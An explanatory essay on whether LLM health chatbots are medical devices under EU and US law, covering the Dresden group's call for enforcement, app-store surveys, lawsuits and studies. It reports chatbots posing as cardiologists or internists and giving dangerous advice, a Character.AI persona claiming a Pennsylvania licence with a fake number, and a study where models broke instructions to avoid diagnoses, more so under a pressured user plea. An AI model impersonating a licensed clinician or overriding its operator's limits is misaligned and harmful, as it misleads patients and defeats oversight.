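# The Else Kröner Fresenius Center's call to enforce medical device law on health chatbots

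## When software that gives health advice is a medical device

*A future role for health applications of large language models*, a review by Oscar Freyer, Isabella Wiest, Jakob Nikolas Kather and Stephen Gilbert, appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in September 2024. It covers the health uses of large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply to text. According to the review, an LLM product that serves a medical purpose needs approval as a medical device in both the United States and the European Union (EU). Such products are nevertheless on the market, and risks such as misdiagnosis and unverified medical advice remain unaddressed. The review calls on regulators to develop rules that suit the technology better and to enforce the existing ones in the meantime. Otherwise, it warns, harm to laypeople would force regulators to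 act late and would also damage the prospects of useful products.

The work comes from the Else Kröner Fresenius Center (EKFZ) for Digital Health, a research centre at TU Dresden, a university in eastern Germany. *Safe use of large language models in medicine*, the centre's announcement of the article, names Gilbert and Kather as leaders of the group. Gilbert is a professor of medical device regulatory science at the centre, and Kather is a professor of clinical artificial intelligence there and an oncologist at Dresden's university hospital. Freyer, a physician, and Wiest also work at the centre, and Wiest has a second post in a department of medicine at Heidelberg University's Mannheim faculty. A follow-up paper, *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025), discloses that Gilbert has consulted for several digital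 health companies and holds share options in one of them, Ada Health, which offers a symptom-assessment app. These interests are relevant because makers of approved software stand to gain if regulators remove unapproved rivals, but anyone can check the legal texts on which the group's argument is based.

Gilbert had made the legal part of the case a year earlier with Hugh Harvey, Tom Melvin, Erik Vollebregt and Paul Wicks, in the *Nature Medicine* paper "Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices". *Dangerous chatbots* (2023), TU Dresden's summary of the paper, lists what chatbots lacked that summer: control of bias, explainability, systems of oversight, validation and transparency. Users could not be certain of the quality or consistency of an answer, or of the evidence behind it. Much of this describes the technology of mid-2023, and models have improved a great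 deal since. The legal claim still holds, because a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for medical use, and it then needs approval however well it works.

### The European test

The European Union regulates medical devices under *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation or MDR, which national authorities enforce in each member state. Article 2 defines a medical device as any article, including software, that the manufacturer intends people to use for one or more listed medical purposes. These include diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis and treatment of disease, with similar purposes listed for injury and disability.

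Whether the software is a medical device then depends on its "intended purpose". The MDR takes this from the label, the instructions for use, promotional and sales material, and the clinical evaluation, which is the manufacturer's assessment of the evidence on safety and performance. The manufacturer's private intentions do not settle it. A promise in an app store listing to identify the cause of a symptom is therefore as much evidence of a medical purpose as the same promise in the manual. Britain applies the same idea to LLMs. Under *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), a blog post from the MHRA, the country's medicines and devices regulator, a model is unlikely to be a device if its developer directs it only to general purposes and makes no medical claims, but likely to be one if the developer adapts or advertises it for medical purposes.

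Gilbert and colleagues use a broader test in their 2023 paper. They argue that LLMs become medical devices when they "enter the realm of medical decision making", according to the Digital Medicine Society's *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (2023), a notice for a discussion of the paper. Users can put a chatbot to that use even if its maker says nothing about medical use, and the MDR's definition does not plainly cover that case.

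The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), which a committee of member-state representatives endorsed and last revised in June 2025, gives more detail on software. It is not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give binding interpretations of the regulation, but it is the closest thing manufacturers have to a manual. Invoicing, staff planning, messaging and fitness apps fall outside device law, as does "simple search", the plain retrieval of records or information. A search function that uses natural language processing and contributes to a medical purpose does not count as simple search, and software that analyses, interprets or creates medical information may be a device if it does so for a medical purpose. One of the guidance's examples is a smartwatch app intended to detect arrhythmia,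 which sends an alarm when it recognises irregular heartbeats.

Under the guidance, the risk of harm is not a criterion for whether software is a medical device. It matters only afterwards, when the manufacturer works out how strictly the law treats the product. Public debate tends to confuse these two questions.

That second step sorts devices into four classes, from I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III (highest risk). For medical software, the class depends mainly on Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the regulation, according to the Finnish medicines agency Fimea's advice to manufacturers. Software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment starts in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

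A device's class determines who checks it. The maker of ordinary class I software declares for itself that the product conforms. From class IIa upwards, a notified body must certify the product. This is an independent organisation that a member state designates under the MDR to test, inspect and certify devices, and without its certificate the manufacturer may not put the CE mark of conformity on the product. The coordination group adds that clinical evidence must support every medical claim. Small changes in the wording of these claims can raise the class. In a worked exercise, *How to get ChatGPT regulatory approved as a medical device*, the consultancy Hardian Health puts an LLM for clinical decision support in class IIa and warns that a further claim to diagnose or treat could easily push it into IIb or III.

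The EU's AI Act, which takes effect in stages, adds to the duties under the MDR, for example by requiring risk management for high-risk medical AI throughout the product's life. It also regulates general-purpose models directly, but in early 2025 Freyer and colleagues thought that guidance and enforcement decisions were still needed to clarify its consequences for LLM health applications.

### The American test

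US law similarly defines a medical device by its purpose, which it calls "intended use". The statutory definition, quoted in the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *General Wellness* (2026), covers articles whose purpose is to diagnose a disease or another condition, or to prevent, treat, relieve or cure disease. *AI in Medicine*, from the Petrie-Flom Center, Harvard's health law centre, makes the point that a maker's own statement of intended use is not enough for a health chatbot to escape regulation.

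In December 2016 Congress took several kinds of software out of the definition. The one that matters most for LLMs concerns clinical decision support, software that helps someone decide about care. The current guidance on it is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version only three weeks old. A function escapes device law if it meets all four of these conditions:

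1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern of measurements such as an electrocardiogram.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, whether about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a *health care professional* about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
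4. It enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

No tool for the public meets the third condition. The FDA states that software giving such recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Its example is a program that helps a person with diabetes calculate an insulin dose from meals, blood glucose and planned activity. The program is a device both because the user is not a professional and because the decision is urgent.

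The FDA may choose not to apply certain requirements to software that counts as a medical device, a policy it announces and calls enforcement discretion. For patient software, it refers makers to other guidance documents that cover the functions it treats this way. It also exercises this discretion for some professional software that offers only one recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate. The policy covers a program that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but if the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA keeps it under oversight.

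The FDA covers wellness software separately in its general wellness guidance of 6 January 2026, which replaced a 2019 version. By statute, software that supports a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease is not a medical device. The FDA also does not intend to examine whether low-risk products are devices if they link healthy habits to living well with a condition such as type 2 diabetes. Classification again depends heavily on the wording of the claim. A wellness product can be marketed as helping to manage stress, but not as helping to treat an anxiety disorder.

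In the United States, makers of software that needs approval usually file a 510(k) submission to show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Hardian Health expects that an LLM, as novel technology, may instead need the slower De Novo route, which is for devices with no such equivalent.

### Three products and where the line falls

A clinic's text message to a patient about a cardiology appointment concerns health care, but its purpose is administrative. EU guidance treats messaging as non-medical, and the FDA lists administrative support of a health care facility among the software functions that US law excludes from the definition of a medical device.

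The same patient then reads an online article on the causes of chest pain. The article is not a device, even though its subject is medical and a bad article could do real harm. It gives every reader the same text, takes in no information about this patient's pain and draws no conclusion about it. A search box that only finds the article doesn't change this.

Now suppose the patient describes the pain to an app whose maker offers it for this use, and the app replies that the cause is probably a strained muscle. The app is a medical device in both the EU and the US because it has produced a probable diagnosis from one person's symptoms. In the EU, Rule 11 points to a high risk class, because someone who mistakes a heart attack for muscle strain may die. In the US, the decision-support exemption doesn't apply because the user is a patient. Whether software is a device depends on whether its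 maker's declared purpose is to draw conclusions about a person or only to give information about a disease.

One real product of the third kind is Health Tracker: BP Monitor, an app tested by Freyer and colleagues. Its "AI Doctor" ran on GPT-4, an LLM from OpenAI. A tester posing as a user reported chest pain and nausea that got worse on the stairs. The chatbot introduced itself as a cardiologist, said the symptoms could be angina, and recommended booking an appointment. Two physicians who assessed the chats judged that this reply neglected the need for immediate care. The app showed a notice when first opened that it was no substitute for professional advice, but Freyer and colleagues still classed it as a medical device because of the purpose it claimed.

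### Why language models fit the system badly

Device law developed around products that do one thing. The European guidance calls for an unambiguous statement of intended purpose that describes every medical function. But an LLM has no fixed range of uses, and a model that summarises letters will also discuss a rash or a drug dose if someone asks. Instructing it to stay within its intended purpose may not be enough. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) examined two popular LLMs and found that they readily gave device-like decision support across a range of scenarios, despite instructions to stay within the FDA's guidance. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but a manufacturer would have to demonstrate this for its own product.

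Variable output makes that demonstration harder. A conventional program gives the same result each time it reads the same electrocardiogram, so testers can generalize from a well-chosen set of cases. An LLM may answer the same question differently the second time, or change its advice when the user rephrases the symptom, so testers have to repeat each case many times and in many wordings. Freyer and colleagues expect useful benchmarks to be easier to build for a narrow clinical task than for a broad one, which suggests that chatbots' versatility makes them harder to test.

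Chatbots also produce invented statements, or hallucinations, which read as fluently as correct ones and give a layperson no sign that anything is wrong. Developers can reduce them with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software fetches passages from a verified collection and the model answers from those. *Chatbots in medicine*, a journal article on certification, recommends this technique for keeping a chatbot within the scope its developer has set. Some risk remains, and the manufacturer still has to show how much.

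Poor explainability matters most under the American exemption, whose fourth condition requires that a professional can review the basis of a recommendation. In 2023 Gilbert and colleagues judged that LLMs failed this condition outright. The 2026 guidance leaves somewhat more room. It accepts a plain-language account of the method, including machine learning, along with the data behind it, validation results and the patient details that shaped the output. A tool for doctors that ties each suggestion to a named guideline might meet the condition, but one that offers only a persuasive paragraph would struggle to do so. Better explanations cannot exempt tools for patients, because those tools already fail the third condition.

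Approval also depends on the product staying as it was when the notified body or the FDA examined it. EU and UK rules require a maker to assess the risks of each update and validate it, according to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The FDA can authorise changes within set limits in advance. A company that rents its model from a larger developer may have little control over when that model changes, and may also lack permission to use it for health advice. Freyer and colleagues note that the providers of most commercially available LLMs restrict clinical decision-making and medical advice in their terms of use, so an app maker could be seeking certification for a device whose main component comes from a supplier that rules out that use.

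## The argument for enforcing the rules now

The Dresden group made its case in three places: the abstract of *A future role for health applications of large language models*, the centre's announcement of that article, and the companion paper of January 2025. Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. A product that gives laypeople specific advice on diagnosis or treatment is a medical device in both the EU and the US, and so needs approval. This wording follows the announcement by the EKFZ for Digital Health.
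2. Such products are on sale without approval and can harm their users, for instance through misdiagnosis. Both points are in the abstract.
3. Authorities have the power to act and are not using it. According to the announcement they have a responsibility to enforce the rules, and in the 2025 paper Freyer and colleagues urge regulators to use "powers they already have". The abstract hints at a motive for holding back: fear of enforcing the law in a market that large technology companies dominate.
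4. If authorities wait, harm to laypeople will force them to act late, and the late action will also set back useful applications. Of the three texts, only the abstract makes this forecast.

The group concludes that regulators should enforce the existing rules now, while they build a framework better suited to LLMs. In the announcement, Gilbert calls for methods to evaluate the new technology and limits his call for enforcement to "clear cases" of unsafe apps on sale.

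The announcement describes the law a little too broadly, because it bases device status on the advice a chatbot gives rather than on the maker's intended purpose. The 2025 paper is more careful and counts only some LLM health applications as devices, especially those that support decisions by laypeople or professionals. The difference hardly matters for an app that its maker sells as a doctor. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), federal regulations also let the FDA look beyond advertising and infer intended use from a product's design and the circumstances of its distribution, and a disclaimer does not change a product's status as a device.

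### Unapproved products on sale

On 7 November 2024 Freyer and colleagues searched Google Play, Apple's App Store and OpenAI's GPT Store, where people can publish customised versions of ChatGPT. They combined the words health, medical, doctor and therapy with AI, LLM and GPT, ran a similar search of the web, and added examples from their own files. The resulting table lists 16 products, 11 for laypeople and 5 for professionals, none of which was approved as a medical device in the EU or the US.

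The authors call the table a selection and ask for a more comprehensive search. It shows that unapproved products exist but doesn't estimate how common they are. A missing approval is also not always a breach. One entry is a World Health Organization assistant that provides health information, and another, Medreport AI, writes clinical documentation, so neither is obviously a medical device. An app for laypeople called "AI doctor - diagnosis and treatment" is much more clearly one. Gilbert's declared share options in Ada Health matter more for this list than for the legal argument, because the authors chose the entries and seven of the 16 offer symptom assessment, which is Ada's business.

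Chu, Modi and colleagues (2025) report a much larger count in *Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep*. In the first week of September 2024, they found 1,055 customised GPTs with a health purpose in OpenAI's store alone, 927 of them aimed at least partly at patients. None appeared in the American, European or Australian lists of approved devices that the team checked. The name or description of 624 included a professional title such as therapist, doctor or nurse. The team worked from names and descriptions and did not test what the GPTs could do. It also stated that not all of the 1,055 candidates for regulation need approval.

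Ten of the 1,055 GPTs accounted for over 300,000 of the more than 360,000 recorded conversations, while the rest averaged roughly 60 each. An authority with few staff could therefore have covered most of the recorded use by examining those ten. The most popular, with over 200,000 conversations, was called "Therapist • Psychologist (non-medical therapy)". A European regulator judging its intended purpose would have to decide whether the two clinical job titles outweigh the disclaimer in brackets.

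### Health Tracker and its AI Doctor

Most of the evidence of danger in the 2025 paper comes from one app, Health Tracker: BP Monitor. Z APPs, a Hong Kong company, released it in June 2023. On several dates in 2023 and 2024 it ranked among the 50 most popular free health and fitness apps on Google Play in Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, and among the top 100 in the United States. By June 2024 it had 19,773 reviews, an average rating of 4.4 out of 5 and an estimated five million or more downloads. Those figures are for the whole app, which also records blood pressure, so they don't show how many people used the chatbot.

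Users could start a chat with the "AI Doctor" directly or choose one of five personas, each a cartoon figure labelled as an expert in a different field of medicine. Every message used two credits, and a corner of the screen showed how many were left. Users who ran out could not ask anything more, even if they were halfway through describing a symptom. Freyer and colleagues object that this game-like design encourages users to rely too much on the chatbot.

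Two reviewers held three conversations with the chatbot, each based on an invented case that a layperson might bring. One was the chest-pain conversation described earlier. Two physicians then used clinical knowledge and guidelines to assess whether the chatbot had mentioned the relevant diagnoses, whether its recommendation was appropriate, and what it should have recommended.

In another conversation, the user had just come off a long-haul flight and reported shortness of breath, anxiety, chest pain and nausea. The chatbot, introducing itself as an internist, suggested jet lag. It recommended rest, fluids, light exercise, relaxation and medication, which it said to check with a doctor or pharmacist first. Long hours of sitting can cause a blood clot that travels to the lungs, a potentially fatal condition called pulmonary embolism, which the chatbot never mentioned. The physicians judged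 the advice dangerous for someone with an embolism and said the chatbot should have told the user to seek medical attention immediately.

The remaining case concerned a user whose sister had died of cancer at 34. The user carried the same gene, feared for a daughter, and was "not sure I can go on". The chatbot offered sympathy, explained that it was an AI and could not give medical advice, and recommended talking to a health care professional. The physicians faulted it for overlooking the user's mental state. They wanted it to suggest a genetic counsellor and professional help for distress or suicidal thoughts. This failure was milder than the jet lag reply because the chatbot did direct the user to a professional.

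The tests consisted of three conversations with a GPT-4 app in 2024, which is too few to give an error rate, and a current model might well recognise the embolism. Freyer and colleagues call the app an "extreme example", so it doesn't represent the whole market. It does show that an app offering diagnoses to the public could climb the charts and stay on sale for more than a year without approval. Approval would have required the developer to assess and reduce the risk of wrong advice, which Freyer and colleagues think it probably never did. If the same app ran on a newer model and answered the flight question correctly, its users would still have no assurance that anyone had checked its other answers.

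### The powers that exist

Under the MDR, national authorities can demand a manufacturer's documents, ask for free samples or access to a device, and inspect premises unannounced. When they have reason to believe a device is unsafe or breaks the rules, they must evaluate it. If they find an unacceptable risk, they must without delay require the company to correct the device and, in proportion to the risk, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the company does not comply, the authorities must prohibit or restrict sales themselves, or take the device off their national market. They then notify the other member states and the European Commission. If nobody objects within two months, every member state must take corresponding measures, so a decision in one country can remove an app from the entire EU.

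An authority can act without proving that anyone has been harmed. Even if a device poses no unacceptable risk, its maker must correct any breach of the regulation, such as a missing certificate, by a deadline. If the maker misses the deadline, the authority must restrict the product or ensure that it is taken off the market. A member state may also restrict a whole category of devices that it considers a potential risk.

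In the United States, the FDA often begins enforcement with a warning letter. In *SeniorLife Technologies, Inc* (2025), it warned a company whose app screened older people for fall risk and early signs of Alzheimer's disease. The company had registered the app as exercise-measuring equipment. The FDA quoted the company's website, which advertised "a quick pre-diagnosis", and concluded that this was a different intended use that required a premarket submission. It asked the company to stop distributing the app for that use and to reply within 15 business days. If the company didn't correct the violations, the agency could seize products, seek an injunction or impose civil penalties.

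SeniorLife's app relied on computer vision and a gaze test, but the FDA's reasoning about the website would apply equally to an LLM app that promises a diagnosis. The agency had sent a similar letter to Exer Labs in February 2025 over a motion-screening app, according to Medtech Insight's *AI-Based Screening Tool For Musculoskeletal Issues Gets US FDA Warning Letter*. A product can stay on the market after such a letter. Reuter (2026), in *FDA drops Whoop warning letter over blood pressure feature*, reported that the FDA dropped its letter to Whoop, a maker of wearable devices, after the company changed its blood pressure feature to meet the requirements for wellness products.

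All these powers work best against companies that regulators can reach. An order from a German authority may have little effect on a small developer in Hong Kong, but Google and Apple have much more to lose in Europe, which is why app stores matter so much to the Dresden group. Freyer and colleagues argue that stores already have a legal duty to stop supplying unsafe medical apps and are failing to meet it.

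European guidance has since made that duty clearer and more conditional. In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group, the committee behind the EU's software guidance, published MDCG 2025-4, a document on apps in online stores. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it covers the MDR and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The developer places an app on the market by uploading it. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-4* (2026), the store may remain an intermediary, but it can become a distributor or importer if it supplies the software directly. The MDR requires a distributor, among other things, to check that a device carries the CE mark. Whatever the store's role, a listing for a medical device must display certain regulatory information before anyone downloads the app.

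This helps only if somebody recognises the app as a device, and the stores' own reviews are a weak check. Apple has people check each submission and Google relies largely on automated review, but neither process is designed to verify clinical validity, according to *Mobile applications for atrial fibrillation self-management*, a 2026 evaluation of heart-rhythm apps. The law firm Matheson credits the guidance with drawing regulators' attention to app stores, though regulators are still considering how to oversee the new obligations.

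### Enforcement since January 2025

In January 2025 Freyer and colleagues reported no evidence that regulators in the EU or the US had enforced the rules against LLM health applications on sale without approval. In Europe, however, an authority could have had an app removed without the public knowing. Under the MDR it must inform the company concerned of a measure against its product, but has to publish only measures of general application. Information that member states exchange can also stay confidential if publishing it might hamper their surveillance. The FDA posts warning letters on its website, so the absence of a letter about a chatbot is stronger evidence of a lack of enforcement in the US.

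Device regulators had not visibly changed course by the spring of 2026. In May, Becker wrote for the law firm Akin that the FDA had neither taken enforcement action against medical chatbots nor issued specific guidance on them (*States Confront Oversight Of Medical Chatbots While FDA Stands Down*, 2026). No public case by the FDA or a European device authority against an LLM health app has emerged since. Also in May, a post from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center made much the same demand as the Dresden group, calling on the FDA to act against ChatGPT Health as an unregulated device.

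American states have acted instead, using other laws. On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets users create chatbot characters and talk to them. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) relies on the state's Medical Practice Act, which lets a court stop the unlicensed practice of medicine without proof of injury. A state investigator had searched the service for "psychiatry" and found "Emilie", a character that was described as a doctor of psychiatry and had about 45,500 user interactions. According to Cooley, Emilie offered a psychiatric assessment, claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a fake licence number. The company says that its characters are fictional and meant for entertainment, and that notices in the chat tell users this.

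The state called its suit the first of its kind by a governor and asked for a preliminary injunction, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*. A month later, a reporter from the newsroom Spotlight PA repeated the investigator's method, and characters on five other services gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers, White (2026) reported in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*. Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI, according to the law firm McDermott's *Character flaw*.

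The claim that authorities do not act is therefore still true of device regulators, as far as the public record shows, but no longer true of American authorities as a whole. The states' action also does not replace the enforcement of device law that the Dresden group wants. Pennsylvania's case is mainly about a chatbot's claim to be a licensed doctor, whereas device law would require evidence that the chatbot's advice is safe. A company could comply in Pennsylvania by removing the title and the licence number, without changing the chatbot's medical answers.

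Fear of large technology companies is a weak explanation for the regulators' restraint. The abstract of *A future role for health applications of large language models* raises it only as a possibility, and Z APPs is not a large technology company, although its chatbot ran on OpenAI's model and its app came through Google's store. State officials have shown little sign of such fear. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general warned 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, that giving mental health advice without a licence is illegal, according to Tech Brew's *A chatbot posed as a doctor*. Cooley attributes the FDA's inaction to timing and limited resources. Freyer and colleagues give another reason in the 2025 paper: enforcement needs public and political confidence in the law, which is unlikely without rules that people consider balanced.

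### Whether waiting makes things worse

The forecast of late and damaging action has found mixed support in the two years since. The best evidence for it comes from mental health, where seven US states had banned AI therapy chatbots by November 2026, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). Such blanket bans can affect careful developers as well as careless ones, which is the kind of damage the Dresden group feared. It is harder to show that earlier FDA enforcement would have prevented these laws, since state legislatures may have had other reasons to pass them.

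In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA instead widened the range of low-risk wellness and decision-support software that it does not actively oversee. Harm may also not be visible enough to force anyone to act. Someone who stays at home with a clot because an app's answer attributed the symptoms to jet lag may never connect the two, and no statistic would record the app's part in it. Occasionally a user does make the connection. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* covers a private suit alleging that ChatGPT's advice delayed care until a massive pulmonary embolism.

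If an authority can remove an illegal and dangerous product, it already has a reason to do so, whether or not this forecast is right. The forecast matters mainly for people who would accept some risk for the sake of innovation, because it gives them their own reason to want enforcement.

### The objection that enforcement amounts to a ban

Critics of strict enforcement can cite the group's own analysis. The Dresden researchers say that LLMs have difficulty gaining approval under current law, and some cautious commentators believe they cannot gain it at all. If those commentators are right, enforcing the rules would remove every LLM product with a medical purpose, however useful, including those that people rely on because they cannot easily see a doctor.

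Freyer and colleagues share part of this worry. They consider both harmful products and a complete lack of approved ones a risk to patients, and they propose rule changes that would make approval more attainable. For now, they want authorities to remove the clearly unsafe tools. In their view, apps like Health Tracker should not be on the market even if LLM products had a legal route to approval, so patients would lose nothing of value if such apps were removed.

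Approval has since proved possible. In December 2025, the FDA cleared software from UpDoc, a clinical AI company that describes it as the first medical device software to use LLMs that interact with patients. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, clinicians use the platform to deploy AI agents, connected to the provider's health records, for certain care-related tasks. That is a much narrower job than answering any medical question from the public. Enforcement would still allow some LLMs that talk to patients, but it might amount to a ban on open-ended symptom chatbots.

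The group's account of why enforcement stalls raises a harder problem. If regulators need public confidence in the rules before they act, the better framework may have to come first, and it is unfinished. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) was still asking for comments on how to assess and monitor medical devices that use generative AI. Limiting action to clear cases eases the problem, since few people would defend a cartoon internist chatbot that mistakes a possible embolism for jet lag. But the group does not say how unsafe an app must be to count as a clear case, and a regulator would need to know that before dealing with the less extreme products on the group's list.

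## Whether the rules reach general-purpose chatbots

An app sold as a doctor is the easy case for device law, but far more people ask general-purpose chatbots their medical questions. By July 2026 more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health, up from 230 million in January, according to OpenAI figures in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Health Tracker, by comparison, had about five million downloads in its first year. If device law covers only apps sold as doctors, enforcement will probably miss most of the medical advice the public gets from LLMs.

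The obstacle is intended purpose, because OpenAI states that ChatGPT is not for diagnosis or treatment, yet anyone can describe a symptom to it and receive a probable cause. OpenAI's usage policy at first prohibited users from giving other people medical advice through ChatGPT, according to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit against the company. Since 29 October 2025 the policy has also prohibited them from using ChatGPT to get personalised medical advice without a licensed professional. OpenAI launched a health feature about ten weeks after that change. The new rule restricts users and doesn't describe what the software does.

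### Three products that give the same answer

The case for treating a chatbot as a medical device is stronger for some products than for others, even when their answers are equally dangerous. Suppose someone whose calf is swollen and painful two days after a long flight consults three products that run on the same model: an app called "AI Doctor", a general-purpose chatbot with a notice that it does not replace a doctor, and a health area within that chatbot, linked to the user's medical records. Each replies that it is probably a pulled muscle and advises rest, overlooking a possible blood clot.

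| Product | Case under EU law | Case under US law |
|---|---|---|
| App called "AI Doctor" | Very strong | Very strong |
| General-purpose chatbot with a disclaimer | Weak | Weak, though the FDA may consider more kinds of evidence |
| Health area linked to medical records | Moderate, and stronger for some functions than others | Moderate to strong for interpreting results, weak for lifestyle advice |

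The rules clearly cover the app in both places, because its name is a medical claim and a small-print notice does not cancel that claim.

A European authority would find it much harder to classify a general-purpose chatbot as a medical device. If the label, instructions and advertising all avoid medical claims, the MDR offers no obvious basis for finding a medical purpose. The maker is most vulnerable on its advertising. A company that promoted its chatbot with stories of users who had found their diagnosis would be making a medical claim, regardless of its terms of use. Broader statements would probably not be enough. The lawyers in the Winters case quote OpenAI's view that "improving human health" will be one of the defining effects of advanced AI, but OpenAI was expressing a hope for the technology, not promising that its chatbot could assess a user's symptoms.

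The FDA may look beyond advertising to a product's design and distribution, but it would need some sign that OpenAI had designed or offered ChatGPT for medical use. OpenAI knows from its own user figures how often people ask the chatbot about their health, but that knowledge alone is probably not enough. Search companies also know that people look up symptoms, and regulators do not treat search engines as medical devices.

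A chatbot's dedicated health area comes closer to having an intended medical purpose. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, a day after the FDA published its new wellness guidance. According to *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, users can connect medical records and apps such as Apple Health, and ChatGPT can then help them understand recent test results, prepare for appointments, plan diet and exercise, or compare insurance. OpenAI also states in the announcement, "It is not intended for diagnosis or treatment."

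That sentence does less to keep the product outside the MDR here than it does for the general chatbot. Monitoring and prognosis are also medical purposes under the MDR, so a product can avoid diagnosis and treatment and still be a device. Software that interprets one patient's blood test to inform a decision about care comes close to the European definition, while software that compares insurance plans is far from it. European authorities may not have had to decide whether ChatGPT Health is a device, because OpenAI did not offer it in the European Economic Area at launch, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health*.

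American law similarly distinguishes software by function. The 2016 legislation excludes software that only stores or displays laboratory results, but not software intended to interpret them. OpenAI's offer to help users understand their results comes close to interpretation. Advice on diet and exercise mostly falls under the FDA's lenient wellness policy.

According to eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* (2026), OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to all eligible US adults in July 2026 and moved it out of its separate area. ChatGPT can now use connected medical information in everyday conversations, so for anyone who connects their records, the general-purpose chatbot and the health area have become one product. Regulators in both the EU and the US can apply device law to a single function of a larger program, but this is much easier when the function has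 its own tab than when any conversation may become medical.

### Function or stated purpose

The Dresden group would give function more weight, as Gilbert and colleagues did in their 2023 paper. In 2025 Ostermann, Freyer, Gilbert and colleagues applied similar reasoning to therapy-like chatbots in an *npj Digital Medicine* article whose title calls a therapy bot that walks and talks like a duck "a medically regulated duck". On this view, a chatbot that conducts something like therapy needs approval even if its maker calls it a companion. The main attraction of this position is that it closes a loophole. If stated purpose decided whether the law applied, a company could avoid device law by adding one sentence to its website without changing the product.

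The study by Weissman and colleagues shows that a written restriction may do little. They told the May 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3 to act as a doctor's office support tool that was not an authorised device. The instructions were to support the professional's judgement and give no specific directives, especially in emergencies. The researchers then asked about preventive care and a time-critical emergency in each of five specialties, and ran every scenario five times. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's replies and 52% of Llama-3's broke the rules by naming a diagnosis or a treatment. When the researchers added a plea from a desperate intern, the figures were 80% for GPT-4 and 36% for Llama-3. The final answers on preventive care all complied.

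These were single instructions to models that are now old, and developers today have better ways to restrict a model. The results are still a reason not to treat a disclaimer as a description of the product. They also show a problem with judging a product by its function, because much of the advice that broke the rules was what a first-aid course teaches, such as calling an ambulance or giving naloxone for an opioid overdose. Weissman and colleagues point out that the FDA has no category for software that helps a bystander. They rated all the suggestions as clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with their own table, where Llama-3 advises giving aspirin for both anaphylaxis and an opioid overdose.

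FDA leaders have leaned towards the opposite position, that chatbots are sources of information. Commissioner Marty Makary told Fox Business in January 2026 that companies whose software simply provides information can do so without FDA regulation. OpenAI's defence is compatible with this, as its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told reporters that ChatGPT is not designed to stand in for a healthcare provider, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2026). A medical encyclopaedia can list the causes of a swollen calf without approval, and a search engine can find the page, so it is fair to ask why a chatbot should need approval to do the same.

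Medical device law should not apply to chatbots' answers to some questions. Scott Winters, the plaintiff in the case against OpenAI, first asked ChatGPT how two of his conditions were connected and whether they often occurred together at his age. An encyclopaedia could have answered that. According to his complaint, he later asked, in February 2025, whether certain results of a prostate test were typical of one condition, and ChatGPT replied that they were not. Unlike a book or search engine, it also asked whether the results were his own and offered to help develop a treatment plan for his symptoms, including medication.

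The same chatbot can provide information in one conversation and draw conclusions about a patient in the next, which makes it hard to classify. Judging by function alone would bring almost every capable chatbot under device law, because all of them will discuss a symptom if someone asks. Relying on the maker's statement of purpose would exempt a chatbot that offers treatment plans. The FDA has not resolved the question. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee has been considering whether generative AI tools for mental health are devices, according to *AI in Health Care*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The agency's discussion paper of August 2026 leaves open which functions count as devices.

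### How laypeople fare with chatbots

The accuracy of general-purpose chatbots affects how much is at stake if they remain outside medical device law, though it doesn't determine whether they are devices. The largest experiment with laypeople is already dated. In that study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute gave 1,298 people in Britain invented medical scenarios and asked them to identify possible conditions and choose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source.

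On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. This was partly because users left out important details and did not always accept a correct suggestion. Newer models may ask better questions, but a high score on written cases is not evidence that they do. The control group is also useful because it allows a comparison between the chatbot and what people would otherwise do at home, which for many is a web search.

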